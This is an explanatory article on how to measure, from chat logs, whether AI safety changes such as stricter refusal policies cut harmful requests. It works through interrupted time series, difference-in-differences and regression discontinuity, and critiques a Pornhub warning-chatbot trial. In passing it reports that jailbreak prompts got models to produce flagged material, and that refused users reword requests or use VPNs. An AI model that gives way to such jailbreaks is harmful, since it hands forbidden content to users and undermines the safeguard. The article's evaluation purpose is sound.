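# Estimating from usage logs whether an AI safety change reduced harmful requests: difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity

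## The question and the records available to answer it

Companies that run AI chat services keep changing their safeguards. They may train the model to refuse more kinds of request, or they may show warnings, suspend accounts or limit how long people can use the product. A safety intervention is a change to a deployed service that aims to reduce harmful use. After making one, the developer wants to know how much difference it made, but often has little evidence beyond the service's own usage logs. Economists have long had the same problem with laws, benefits and health programmes, which governments also tend to introduce without an experiment. Two of their methods, difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity, can also be applied to chat logs.

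The worked examples from here on use one invented chat service. After the service adopts a stricter refusal policy, its flag rate falls from 40 to 30. The flag rate is the number of harmful requests that a classifier (a program that scores text for signs of harm) detects per 100,000 conversations. A harmful request is a user message that asks for something the service's policy forbids, whether or not the service complies.

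The rate of harmful requests has dropped by a quarter. The policy may have caused the whole drop, if users learned that asking was pointless. But the rate could also have fallen without the policy, because the school term ended or a marketing campaign brought in many ordinary conversations that diluted it. Or users may have taken their harmful requests to a rival service, in which case the policy caused the drop but prevented little harm.

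### What a log holds

A developer's production log typically has an entry for each message, with the time, account, model version, text, classifier scores and resulting action (an answer, refusal, block or warning). Developers keep these logs private. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built a public log, *WildChat*, by giving people free access to ChatGPT models in return for consent to publish the transcripts. They collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. An extended release runs to July 2025. Its fields include the model, timestamp, number of turns, language, moderation results, country, state and a hashed IP address (a scrambled code that replaces the user's internet address), according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026).

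WildChat has no accounts, which makes it hard to track individual users by IP address, since offices and campuses can share one address and one person can have several. To remove likely shared networks, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) dropped every hashed address that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, or with more than 161 conversations. That removed 3,099 addresses, under 0.2% of the total, and with them 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the traffic. Even after this cleaning, the study treats its user-level results with caution. A developer with account identifiers can follow the same people from before a change to after it and see whether they stopped making harmful requests or stopped using the service, although people with several accounts remain a problem.

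Even a very detailed log may not include the rollout rule, which is how the developer decided who would get the intervention and when. The rule may be in a meeting note or somebody's memory, but it matters as much as any field in the log. If a developer sends a new safeguard first to the region that had the worst month, for example, that region already differs from the others before the safeguard takes effect.

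### Whom an intervention reaches

Some interventions change the model itself and so reach every user of that version at once. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), for example, describes training models to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could enable violence.

Others depend on a score or on an account's record. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that monitor conversations as they happen. When one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Anthropic can also warn accounts that show patterns of violation or, in severe cases, terminate them. OpenAI has trained people review automated flags before it bans an account, and it notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

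Usage caps often depend on age. Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, set a two-hour daily limit for teenagers, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. From 25 November 2025, the service barred under-18s from open-ended chat.

These differences determine what an analyst can compare. If a refusal policy reaches all users on the same day, there is no unaffected group to compare them with. For a block that starts at a particular score, the analyst can use the many messages that scored just below it as a comparison group.

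### Requests, completions and harm

The flag rate counts requests. People often confuse it with harmful completions, which are harmful requests that the service fulfilled, and with harm in the world after a chat ends.

Suppose the hypothetical service's classifier detects every harmful request, and the model fulfilled 40% of them under the old policy and fulfils 10% under the new one.

| Per 100,000 conversations | Harmful requests | Share fulfilled | Harmful completions |
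|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 40 | 40% | 16 |
| After the policy | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| After the policy, had users asked as often as before | 40 | 10% | 4 |

Harmful completions drop by 13, and 12 of those would have gone even if no user had changed their behaviour, because a refused request produces no completion. The service could therefore truthfully announce an 81% fall in harmful completions, but most of that fall would show only that the model now follows the policy.

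A refusal policy lowers completions of harmful requests almost by definition, but the effect is still worth checking because models do not always follow the policy and some users find ways around it. Zhao and colleagues tracked seven widely shared jailbreak prompts, which are messages that trick a model into producing what it should refuse. Between 16% and 71% of the replies contained flagged material, depending on the prompt.

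A safety change does not necessarily reduce harmful requests. A refused user may give up, go elsewhere, or reword the message and try again, which adds a second harmful request to the log. Using public chatbot logs, Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found that refusals led users of some models to end conversations sooner but had no detectable effect on users of others.

The two outcomes have diverged in real data. In April and May 2023, a larger share of chatbot turns than of user turns in WildChat was toxic. After June, the chatbot share fell sharply, below the user share. Zhao and colleagues attribute this change mainly to a model update that OpenAI released on 27 June, but they don't compare it with data from users who stayed on an older model, so the attribution rests on timing. Toxicity is also an imprecise measure of harm, since sexual content made up 89% of the user turns that OpenAI's moderation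 tool flagged.

A company's own before-and-after figures may also describe the model's replies and not users' requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, after an update, replies fell short of the desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often across several areas of mental health. It separately reports that about 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The improvement in replies does not show whether fewer people raised the subject, and OpenAI does not suggest that it does. These users were in distress and were not trying to misuse the service, but the same distinction between replies and requests applies to misuse. OpenAI also warns that its measurements may change as its methods and users do.

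Microsoft offers firms that run OpenAI models on its cloud a chart of the block rate, the share of requests that a content filter stops, and recommends it for understanding "trends of harmful requests from users". But the block rate also depends on the filter's settings. If a firm tightens its filter, the rate goes up even if users send the same requests as before.

Enforcement counts measure harm even less directly. In January Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, and in July Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. Better detection, more users or a wave of automatically created accounts could each have contributed to this nearly eightfold rise, so it does not show that misuse grew by the same factor. A successful crackdown and a worsening problem could both increase bans, so the count alone cannot distinguish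 between them.

The log records only activity within the service, so it cannot show whether a fulfilled request led to a crime, or whether a refused user found the same material through a search engine. Evidence on these outcomes is thin across the field. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as covered in TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, counts twice as many companies with published safety frameworks as a year earlier, but adds that "real-world evidence of their effectiveness remains limited". With logs alone, an analyst can hope to estimate effects on requests and completions, but any claim about harm needs other data.

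### The effect on the treated

To say that the policy reduced harmful requests is to compare two versions of the same month, one with the policy and one without it. Statisticians write this down with potential outcomes. Take a user, i, in the month after the change. Let Yᵢ(1) be that user's flag rate if the new policy applies to them, and Yᵢ(0) their flag rate in the same month if it does not. The effect of the policy on this user is

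Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).

"Without the policy" means under the old refusal policy, when the service already refused 60% of harmful requests, not a service with no safeguards. The alternative must be specified because, as Holland (1986) points out in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause.

Only one of the two values ever occurs, because a user either had the new policy that month or did not, so no log can contain both. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and saw two ways around it. One is to assume that the outcome would have stayed the same without the change, as people do when they flick a switch and conclude that it turned on the light. That conclusion would be much weaker if the bulb had been flickering all evening, and flag rates fluctuate too. The other way is to estimate an average effect over many people, some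 of whom received the treatment and some of whom did not. Both ways rest on assumptions that the data usually cannot test.

The average that matters most here is the effect on the treated. Call the users who received the policy the treated group, and write Dᵢ = 1 for each of them. With E for an average and the vertical bar for "among",

effect on the treated = E[Yᵢ(1) | Dᵢ = 1] − E[Yᵢ(0) | Dᵢ = 1].

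In words, the policy's effect is the treated group's actual flag rate minus the rate the same group would have had in the same month without the policy. The log shows that the first rate is 30 per 100,000 conversations. The second rate is not in the log, and the answer depends on it. If the rate would have stayed at 40, the policy prevented 10 harmful requests per 100,000 conversations. If it would have fallen to 32 anyway, the policy prevented 2. If it would have fallen to 27, the policy added 3, perhaps because refused users kept rewording and resending their requests. The previous month's rate of 40 is a guess at the missing rate, and not always a good one.

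The average also needs a choice of weights. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in their practitioner's guide *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, treat this choice as part of the question rather than a technical detail. In their example of American states that expanded public health insurance in 2014, California is 4.5% of the states but 27.7% of the adults. Similarly, a small number of heavy users can produce much of a chat service's traffic. A flag rate counts every conversation equally, so those users dominate it, and an average that counted every user equally could be quite different.

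### Why developers often do not run an experiment

A randomised experiment, or A/B test, would provide the missing quantity directly. The developer gives the new policy to a random half of users and keeps the old one for the rest. The two halves otherwise differ only by chance, so with enough users the second half's flag rate closely approximates what the first half's would have been under the old policy. Online companies routinely test prompts and features this way.

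Refusals are harder to test because, as Kireyev points out, testing a refusal policy means deliberately complying with risky prompts that the policy would otherwise refuse. This leaves some users, and the people they might harm, without a protection. The change may also be urgent. A developer who discovers that people are using a loophole to write extortion messages will want to close it for everyone immediately, and few would argue for leaving it open for half of the users to measure the effect better.

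Many firms could not run the randomised test. A company that builds its product on another developer's model has no control over what that model refuses, and switching models would change ability, style, speed and cost along with refusals. It is also too late for anyone to randomise a change made in 2023.

Experiments are still better evidence than logs. Kireyev, whose own method uses logs, prefers A/B testing for measuring population effects where it is available. The ethical objection to experiments is also weaker for safeguards other than refusals, since withholding a reminder or a daily limit from some users for a month is far less serious than answering their dangerous questions. Some experiments have studied harmful behaviour directly. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) randomly assigned consenting Reddit users who had posted toxic comments to talk with a chatbot or not, and found no measurable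 fall in their toxic behaviour. A developer that must release a safeguard gradually can sometimes randomise the order in which users receive it. The methods below are for the many cases without random assignment.

### Two designs that use the rollout itself

Difference-in-differences needs a comparison group, meaning users, regions or products that had not received the intervention at that time. Suppose the invented service had introduced its refusal policy in one region first. The analyst subtracts the change in flag rate in a region still on the old policy from the change over the same weeks in the first region. The two regions can start at different levels, but they must satisfy parallel trends, the assumption that without the policy both would have changed by the same average amount. Baker and colleagues trace the idea to the physician Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s and call it the most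 common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. Its weak point in a chat service is the rollout rule, because developers rarely choose the first region at random.

Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, describe the design's ingredients as a score (also called the running variable), a cutoff, and a rule that treats only the cases on one side of the cutoff. In a study they cite, American counties above a certain poverty rate in 1960 got help applying for money from Head Start, a social services programme, and counties just below it did not. Comparing the two groups gave an estimate of the programme's effect on child mortality. A chat service creates a similar cutoff if it blocks every message above some classifier score or limits daily use for anyone under 18. Cases just on either side of the cutoff should be similar, unless people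 can adjust their own score precisely, as a 17-year-old can by entering a false birthday. The estimate also applies only to cases near the cutoff, so comparing borderline messages gives little guidance on the most dangerous ones.

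## What a before-and-after comparison can show

Both of those designs need a comparison group, and the developer has none when a refusal policy reaches every user on the same day. The usual alternative is a before-and-after comparison, which is the flag rate in a period after the change minus the rate in a period before it. For the invented service, the difference is 30 − 40 = −10 harmful requests per 100,000 conversations. This is the policy's effect only if the rate would have stayed at 40 without the policy.

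An analyst with only one month of data on each side of the change can't judge how likely that is, but a longer record helps. Suppose the flag rate in the six months before the policy was 50, 48, 46, 44, 42 and 40. It was already falling by 2 a month, and at that pace it would have reached 38 the next month without the policy. The policy therefore accounts for only 8 of the drop of 10.

### Adding the trend

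An interrupted time series turns this reasoning into a regression. The analyst fits one line to the months before the change and lets the line jump and tilt when the change arrives:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

Yₜ is the flag rate in month t. T is the first month with the policy (month 7 here), and Dₜ is 0 before month T and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level of the old trend, and β₁ is its monthly change. The change in level, β₂, is the gap between the actual rate and the old trend in month T. The change in slope, β₃, is how much that gap changes each month afterwards. εₜ is the variation that the lines don't explain.

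Suppose the rate in the six months after the change runs from 30 down to 25.

| Month | Actual flag rate | Old trend, continued | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (last before the policy) | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 7 | 30 | 38 | −8 |
| 8 | 29 | 36 | −7 |
| 9 | 28 | 34 | −6 |
| 10 | 27 | 32 | −5 |
| 11 | 26 | 30 | −4 |
| 12 | 25 | 28 | −3 |

The fitted equation is Yₜ = 52 − 2t − 8Dₜ + (t − 7)Dₜ, so the level drops by 8 and the slope rises by 1. Comparing six-month averages would have been badly wrong, because the rate fell by 17.5, from an average of 45 before the policy to 27.5 after it, but averaged only 5.5 below the old trend after the policy.

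If the old trend had continued in a straight line, the policy's effect would have faded from 8 to 3 in half a year, perhaps because users learned to reword their requests. But the trend could not have stayed straight for long, since the line reaches zero in month 26. If the rate had been about to level off at 40, the same log would imply that the effect grew from 10 to 15. More data from after the change would not show which estimate is right, because they rest on different assumptions about what would have happened in those months without the policy.

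### What has to be true

The estimate is causal only if the old trend is a good forecast of what the rate would have been without the policy, and nothing else moved the rate at that date. The second condition is hard to meet in a chat service. A developer may release new refusal training together with a new model that attracts different users and gets used for different things. The regression would then attribute the whole break to the policy, even if the change in users and uses caused part of it.

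The count must also measure the same thing throughout. If the service replaced its classifier in the same week, and the new one missed a tenth of the harmful requests the old one caught, the flag rate would fall from 40 to 36 even if users' requests stayed the same.

Events before the change can also distort the comparison. If the service announces the policy in advance, users may hurry to send their requests while they still can, an effect called anticipation. Month 6 might then be 44 instead of 40, and the simple comparison would show a drop of 14. The developer may also have acted because of an unusually bad month. An ordinary month usually follows an unusually bad one, a pattern called mean reversion, so part of the drop would have happened without the change.

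Analysts can check for some other explanations of a change. They can rerun the regression as if the policy had begun in month 4, when there should be no break. They can also check whether requests that the policy should not affect, such as requests for recipes, changed at the same time. With more than a year of data, they can adjust for seasonal patterns, which they cannot distinguish from a trend using only six months. Some analysts use only the days nearest the change, a design called regression discontinuity in time, but another event on the same date would bias the estimate just as much.

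A developer can also withdraw the intervention and see whether the rate goes back up. This is rare for the same reasons that experiments on refusals are rare, but one well-documented trial did it.

### The reThink trial

The reThink trial, run on the UK version of the pornography site Pornhub, is one of the few cases in which researchers have judged a safety intervention by logged harmful searches. When a user searched for a term linked to child sexual abuse material, the site showed a warning page that referred them to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline. The page later included a chatbot that used buttons and prewritten replies, with no generative AI. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) analysed the records for the University of Tasmania in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*.

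| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 February 2021 | The warning page starts |
| 14 July 2021 | The daily search data begin |
| 14 January 2022 | The data break off |
| 8 March 2022 | The data resume |
| 11 March 2022 | The chatbot joins the warning |
| 11 May and 8 June 2023 | The wording of the warning changes |
| 6 July to 3 August 2023 | The chatbot is off |
| 31 August 2023 | The data end |

The main comparison uses three Julys, which removes seasonal differences. In July 2021, with the warning alone, 0.101% of searches triggered it. In July 2022, with the chatbot added, 0.080% did. In July 2023, with the chatbot off, the share was 0.0875%. The differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, and Scanlan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot reduced these searches. They also credit the warning. So does the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity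 that built the chatbot, in its announcement *Pioneering chatbot reduces searches for illegal sexual images of children* (2024).

The search totals provide almost no evidence for the claim about the warning. The data begin nearly five months after the warning was introduced, so nobody can compare the rates before and after it. The evaluators had planned to include the earlier period but did not receive data for it.

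The chatbot at least has data from before its launch, though they are poor. An interrupted time series depends heavily on the level just before the change, and these data are missing for more than seven weeks and resume only three days before the launch. That leaves comparisons across a whole year, during which much else could have changed. For instance, the site's UK traffic ranged from 2.3 million to 4.5 million searching sessions a day over the trial. Because the outcome is a share of all searches, an influx of ordinary users would lower it even if the number of harmful searches stayed the same.

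Scanlan and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the whole period and found a clear downward trend. This line uses β₀ and β₁ from the equation above but has no break, so it cannot separate a decline that the chatbot caused from one that was already under way. They acknowledge that several factors may have contributed, and attribute the fall to reThink "at least in part".

The list of trigger terms was not fixed either. Aylo, the company that runs Pornhub, chooses the terms. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, there are more than 28,000, and Aylo updates them constantly. Adding terms would raise the share and could hide part of a real fall. Removing ambiguous terms would lower the share, as would users learning which words to avoid. Without a dated record of the changes, or a recount using one fixed list, an analyst cannot tell how much of the change in the share came from changes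 to the list.

#### Days and sessions

The significance tests probably overstate how much information the data contain. One test compared the chatbot's first month with the same weeks a year later and found a lower share in the second year (t = 3.63). The chatbot was running in both periods, so the result concerns the decline during the trial, not the difference between having a chatbot and having none. The test also treats the 62 daily values as independent, but high days tend to follow high days because the same users, news and trigger list carry over from one day to the next.

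A standard approximation shows how much this could matter. If each day's value has a correlation of ρ with the day before, and the correlation dies away steadily over longer gaps, then n days carry about as much information about an average as

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent days. With ρ = 0.5, the 62 days are worth about 21, and the test statistic shrinks from 3.63 to about 2.1, on the edge of significance. With ρ = 0.7 they are worth about 11, and it shrinks to 1.5, which is well short. The evaluation does not report the correlation or mention a correction for it.

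A different problem is that one person could have several sessions. The site identified each session by a browser cookie, so clearing cookies or using another phone began a new one. Almost 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one, and Scanlan and colleagues suggest that these users stopped in response. In *Chatbots and warning messages*, a paper from the charity that runs the helpline, Smith (2024) concludes that one message was enough to stop them for that session.

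But the site warned everyone who typed a listed term, so there is no record of how many people would have stopped after one such search without a warning. Some had typed the term by accident, and others had little chance to try again. In about 41% of the single-warning sessions, the warning came in response to the user's first action, and those sessions contained fewer than three searches on average. People may also have come back in a new session or gone to another site, as the evaluators point out. An AI developer would have the same difficulty if it counted how few warned accounts offend again.

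#### Switching the chatbot off

The withdrawal in July 2023 is the best evidence in the trial. A slow decline in harmful searches could explain why their share was lower in July 2022 than in July 2021, but not why it rose after the withdrawal. Any rival explanation has to account for both the fall and the rise.

The share fell by about 21 searches per 100,000 between the first two Julys, and with the chatbot off it was about 7 higher than in July 2022. If the chatbot had caused the whole fall and its effect had ended as soon as it was turned off, the share should have risen by about 21. The chatbot may have caused about a third of the fall, and something else the rest. Some users may also have changed their habits permanently, in which case the rise understates the chatbot's effect.

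Even the 7 is uncertain, because the wording of the warning had also changed. July 2022 had the original text and the chatbot, while July 2023 had the third version of the text and no chatbot. Comparing the 28 days without the chatbot with the 28 days just before, when the wording was the same, would be cleaner. Scanlan and colleagues instead compare those 28 days with the earlier Julys and with the chatbot period as a whole.

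The chatbot's return on 3 August should have been a second test. The evaluators report that the share after the return differed significantly from the share while the chatbot was off, but do not say in which direction. They also found no difference between these last weeks and the original warning-only period. If the chatbot works, the share should be lower with it than without it, so the lack of a difference counts against the causal reading. The evaluators advise caution, though, because the last two periods were short. Smith reports that the evaluators considered the month without the chatbot too short for reliable analysis, but still lists the rise in that month among the trial's main results.

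Taken together, the records make a small effect of the chatbot plausible and leave its size open.

#### Other evidence on warnings

*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized experiment that gives better evidence that warnings can deter people. The researchers set up a decoy website that advertised "barely legal" pornography and randomly assigned 474 people who tried to visit it. About a fifth saw no warning, and the rest saw one of three messages. Three quarters of those without a warning tried to enter the site, compared with 35% to 47% of those who saw one. The unwarned group shows how many people would have carried on anyway, which is not known for reThink. But the experiment covers only one decision about one site, so it does not show whether people search less over the following months.

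AI services are now adopting similar warnings. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in November 2026, and Joel Scanlan of the reThink evaluation was among its advisers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives no figure for the warnings' effect.

### What AI developers publish

OpenAI's published figures on its safety updates mostly concern the model's replies. Its October 2025 estimates compare the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August with an update from 3 October. OpenAI reports how the replies changed in live traffic and on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations in each area. It also reports the share of weekly users whose messages show signs of a problem.

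| Area | Change in undesired replies, live traffic | Change in undesired replies, test conversations | Weekly users showing signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | −65% | −89% (from 73% to 8%) | 0.07% |
| Suicide and self-harm | −65% | −61% (from 23% to 9%) | 0.15% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about −80% | −94% (from 50% to 3%) | 0.15% |

Only the last column concerns what users wrote, and OpenAI gives no earlier figure to set beside it.

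The live-traffic column is a before-and-after comparison, so its reductions could partly reflect a change in the mix of conversations between August and October. At about the same time as it retrained the model, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It credits the fall in the suicide and self-harm row to the new model and additional safeguards together. That combined effect may be the right thing to measure if the question is whether the whole package worked, but it does not show which part to keep. The reductions are also relative. A fall from 20% to 7% and a fall from 2% to 0.7% are both 65% reductions, and OpenAI does not publish the underlying rates for live traffic.

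To compare replies, a developer can run the same saved messages through the old and new models. This is better than comparing two periods because nothing about the users differs. The test column does something close to this, but its choice of cases is a weakness. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such tests tend to overstate the new model's improvement. The same document covers misuse, where the gains were smaller. For example, the share of acceptable replies to requests about violent wrongdoing rose from 78% to 83%, and the share for extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%.

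Rerunning saved messages works less well for long conversations, because a different reply would have changed what the user wrote next. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) therefore defines the effect of a model's policy over all the conversations the policy might produce, rather than over one fixed transcript. For the same reason, rerunning saved messages cannot show whether users would have made fewer harmful requests.

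Later figures in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) have the same scope. They concern an update that helps the model notice danger building up over time. In long test conversations, safe replies improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the signs were spread over several conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. All four figures measure replies in internal tests that imitate high-risk situations. OpenAI does not state whether they are relative changes or percentage points.

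### Published estimates for chatbots

A brief search of research preprints in late 2026 found no difference-in-differences or regression discontinuity estimate of the effect of a chatbot safety change. Companies may have made such estimates internally, since they hold the logs and know the rollout rules.

The closest public studies differ in design or in what they measure. Zhao and colleagues compared toxic replies before and after the June 2023 model update. The Reddit experiment in *Taming Toxic Talk* measured people's later behavior, including how often they commented and whether moderators acted against them in the following month, but it did not study the chatbot's safeguards.

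*Safety Nudges* (2026) comes closer to a safety change, since it tested a tool that warns people about risks while they use AI chatbots. Participants reported checking the chatbot's answers less often while the tool was on. When asked later about chats without it, 26 of 45 said they now checked more than before the study, and two said less. According to the paper, the difference between these results may reflect what people were doing at the time or how they were asked, not the tool alone. The study had no group that went without the warnings, so it cannot separate these explanations.

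## Difference-in-differences with two groups

A group that does not receive an intervention shows what else was changing at the time. Suppose the hypothetical service introduces its stricter refusal policy in one region and keeps the old policy in another, and the flag rate then falls in both regions.

| Harmful requests per 100,000 conversations | Month before | Month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
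| Treated region | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Comparison region | 25 | 22 | −3 |
| Gap between the regions | 15 | 8 | −7 |

The comparison region's rate fell by 3 without the new policy. If the treated region's rate would also have fallen by 3 without it, to 37, then the policy prevented 7 harmful requests per 100,000 conversations, which is less than the full drop of 10.

The same four numbers give different estimates under different assumptions. The before-and-after estimate is −10. Comparing the two regions in the second month gives +8, which would suggest that the policy increased harmful requests. That comparison assumes the regions would have had equal rates without the policy, whereas difference-in-differences assumes only that their rates would have changed by the same amount. Baker and colleagues treat this two-group, two-period comparison as the building block of more complicated designs,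 including rollouts in several waves.

### Where parallel trends enters

The calculation follows from the definition of the effect on the treated. Let Yᵢ₁ be user i's flag rate in the month before the policy and Yᵢ₂ the rate in the month after. As before, (1) marks the rate with the policy, (0) the rate without it, and Dᵢ = 1 the treated group. E is an average that weights users by their number of conversations, so it equals the group's flag rate. The aim is to find

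effect on the treated = E[Yᵢ₂(1) | Dᵢ = 1] − E[Yᵢ₂(0) | Dᵢ = 1].

*What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) works through the remaining steps one assumption at a time. Subtracting the treated group's earlier rate without the policy from both averages leaves the difference between them unchanged:

= E[Yᵢ₂(1) − Yᵢ₁(0) | Dᵢ = 1] − E[Yᵢ₂(0) − Yᵢ₁(0) | Dᵢ = 1].

The average after the minus sign is the change that the treated region would have had without the policy, which no log contains. Parallel trends is the assumption that it equals the comparison region's change:

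E[Yᵢ₂(0) − Yᵢ₁(0) | Dᵢ = 1] = E[Yᵢ₂(0) − Yᵢ₁(0) | Dᵢ = 0].

After this substitution, the analyst can measure everything in the formula, provided two more assumptions hold. The treated region's rate in the first month must be unaffected by the coming policy (no anticipation), and the comparison region's rate in the second month must be unaffected by the policy next door (no spillover). Then

effect on the treated = E[Yᵢ₂ − Yᵢ₁ | Dᵢ = 1] − E[Yᵢ₂ − Yᵢ₁ | Dᵢ = 0] = (30 − 40) − (22 − 25) = −7.

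The four rates cannot confirm parallel trends, because the assumption concerns a month without the policy that the treated region never had. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, give a simple model in which it holds:

Yᵢₜ(0) = αᵢ + φₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here αᵢ is the part of user i's outcome that stays the same over time, φₜ is whatever affects everyone equally in month t, and εᵢₜ is everything else. Subtracting one month from the other removes αᵢ, and subtracting one region from the other removes φₜ. The estimate is therefore still valid if the treated region has more users who habitually send harmful requests, but not if something else, such as a school holiday, changes requests in that region alone that month. The developer's reason for choosing the region also matters. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) shows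 that parallel trends depends on what determined who got the treatment.

In practice, analysts usually obtain the estimate from a regression, which also provides a standard error:

Yᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁Dᵢ + β₂Postₜ + β₃(Dᵢ × Postₜ) + error,

where Postₜ is 1 in the month after the change and 0 before it. In the example, β₀ = 25, β₁ = 15, β₂ = −3 and β₃ = −7. The last of these is the difference-in-differences estimate.

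### Who is in the averages

The method needs only four averages, so the analyst can use logs without account identifiers and doesn't have to observe the same users in both months. But the mix of users may change. If the treated region's heaviest users leave after their first refusal, its flag rate falls and the policy has reduced harmful requests on the service, even if nobody who stays behaves differently. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs*, point out that when the mix changes, the estimate usually describes the people present in the later period. Adjusting for users' characteristics as if the mix had stayed the same can add bias.

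The choice of weights can also change the sign of an estimate. In a study of public health insurance, Baker and colleagues compare death rates among adults aged 20 to 64 in 2013 and 2014. When every county counts equally, deaths per 100,000 rose by 9.3 in the states that expanded insurance and by 9.1 in the others, and the estimate is +0.1 (the increases are rounded). When counties are weighted by their adult population, the increases are 3.7 and 6.3, and the estimate is −2.6. Both calculations are valid, but the first is about the average county and the second is about the average adult.

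### Anticipation and spillover

If a rush of requests before an announced policy had raised the treated region's earlier rate from 40 to 44, the estimate would be (30 − 44) − (22 − 25) = −11, although the policy's effect in the following month was still −7. The error of 4 equals the size of the rush. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) derives this bias in general and traces it to the decision to adopt a policy, which can change behaviour before the policy starts. An analyst who knows the announcement date can avoid the problem by using a month before the announcement as the baseline, which treats the announcement as the start of the intervention.

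Without that date, anticipation is hard to distinguish from a failure of parallel trends, since either could make the treated region's rate rise just before the policy. The two errors can also cancel. If the treated region's rate would have risen by 4 relative to the comparison region's anyway, a rush of 4 would make the estimate correct by accident. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) therefore examines both together. It still assumes that nobody in the comparison group wrongly expects to be treated, which may not hold if users there read the same announcement.

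Spillover distorts the comparison region's rate instead. Some refused users might reach the service through the other region, for example with a VPN, software that disguises a user's location. Suppose the rate there was 22 but would have been 20 without them. Without the policy, the comparison region's rate would then have fallen by 5, and the treated region's rate would have been 35. The true effect is −5, but the estimate is still −7. Spillover can also make the policy look weaker than it was. If news of the refusals discourages users in the comparison region, part of that region's fall is an effect of the policy, and the estimate wrongly subtracts it.

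### The same change, or the same percentage change

The estimate of −7 assumes that, without the safety change, the treated region's rate would have fallen by the same number of requests per 100,000 as the comparison region's. It might instead have fallen by the same percentage, 12%, which would have taken it to 35.2.

| | Additive trends | Proportional trends |
|---|---|---|
| Treated region's rate without the policy | 40 − 3 = 37 | 40 × 22/25 = 35.2 |
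| Actual rate | 30 | 30 |
| Effect per 100,000 conversations | −7 | −5.2 |
| Relative effect | −19% | −15% |

Both versions show a moderate reduction here, but they can also give effects in opposite directions. Suppose harmful requests per 100,000 had fallen from 40 to 33 in the treated region and from 20 to 15 in the comparison region. On the additive scale, the treated region would have fallen by 5 without the policy, to 35, so the policy prevented 2 harmful requests per 100,000. On the proportional scale, it would have fallen by a quarter, to 30, so the policy increased harmful requests by 10%.

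The two scales agree only if the regions start at the same rate or the comparison region's rate does not change. The choice of scale therefore matters less when the two regions start at similar rates.

Knowing why the comparison region's rate fell also helps. If ordinary conversations grew by about 14% in both regions while the number of harmful requests stayed the same, both flag rates would fall by 12%, which supports the proportional version. But if a script that had been sending 3 harmful requests per 100,000 conversations in each region stopped running, both rates would fall by 3 per 100,000.

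*Logs with zeros?* (2022) applies the proportional version to a study of bribes paid to customs officers before and after a 2008 cut in tariffs on trade between Mozambique and South Africa. The average bribe on the affected products fell from 10,527 to 465 meticais (Mozambique's currency), while the average on other products fell by 75%, from 4,742 to 1,172. If bribes on the affected products had also fallen by 75%, they would have averaged 2,602, so the tariff cut reduced them by 82%. Under the additive version, that average would have been 6,957 and the reduction 93%. The fall was so large that both versions lead to the same broad conclusion, but few safety changes are likely to have effects of that size.

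#### When the choice of scale does not matter

*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) proves that an analyst can ignore the scale of the outcome, because parallel trends holds for every strictly monotonic transformation of it, such as a logarithm or square root, only if the whole distribution of outcomes would have changed in parallel without the treatment. If the outcome is each user's number of harmful requests in a month, the share of users with no such requests, the share with at most one, and so on would each have to change by the same number of percentage points in both regions.

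This can happen in three ways. Treatment may be as good as randomly assigned, so that both groups have the same distribution. The distribution in each group may stay the same over time. Or the population may be a mixture of people who are as good as randomly assigned to the groups and people whose distribution is stable over time. In any other case, the analyst has to argue for a particular scale.

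Roth and Sant'Anna also provide a test of their condition. Under the condition, the treated group's distribution without the treatment would be its earlier distribution plus the change in the comparison group's distribution. If that calculation gives a negative share of people at some value, the condition must be false. In an illustration using American minimum wages, the implied share of people earning roughly $5 to $7 an hour was negative for 2007 to 2015, and the test rejected the condition for that period but not for 2010 to 2015. Passing the test does not prove that the choice of scale is harmless.

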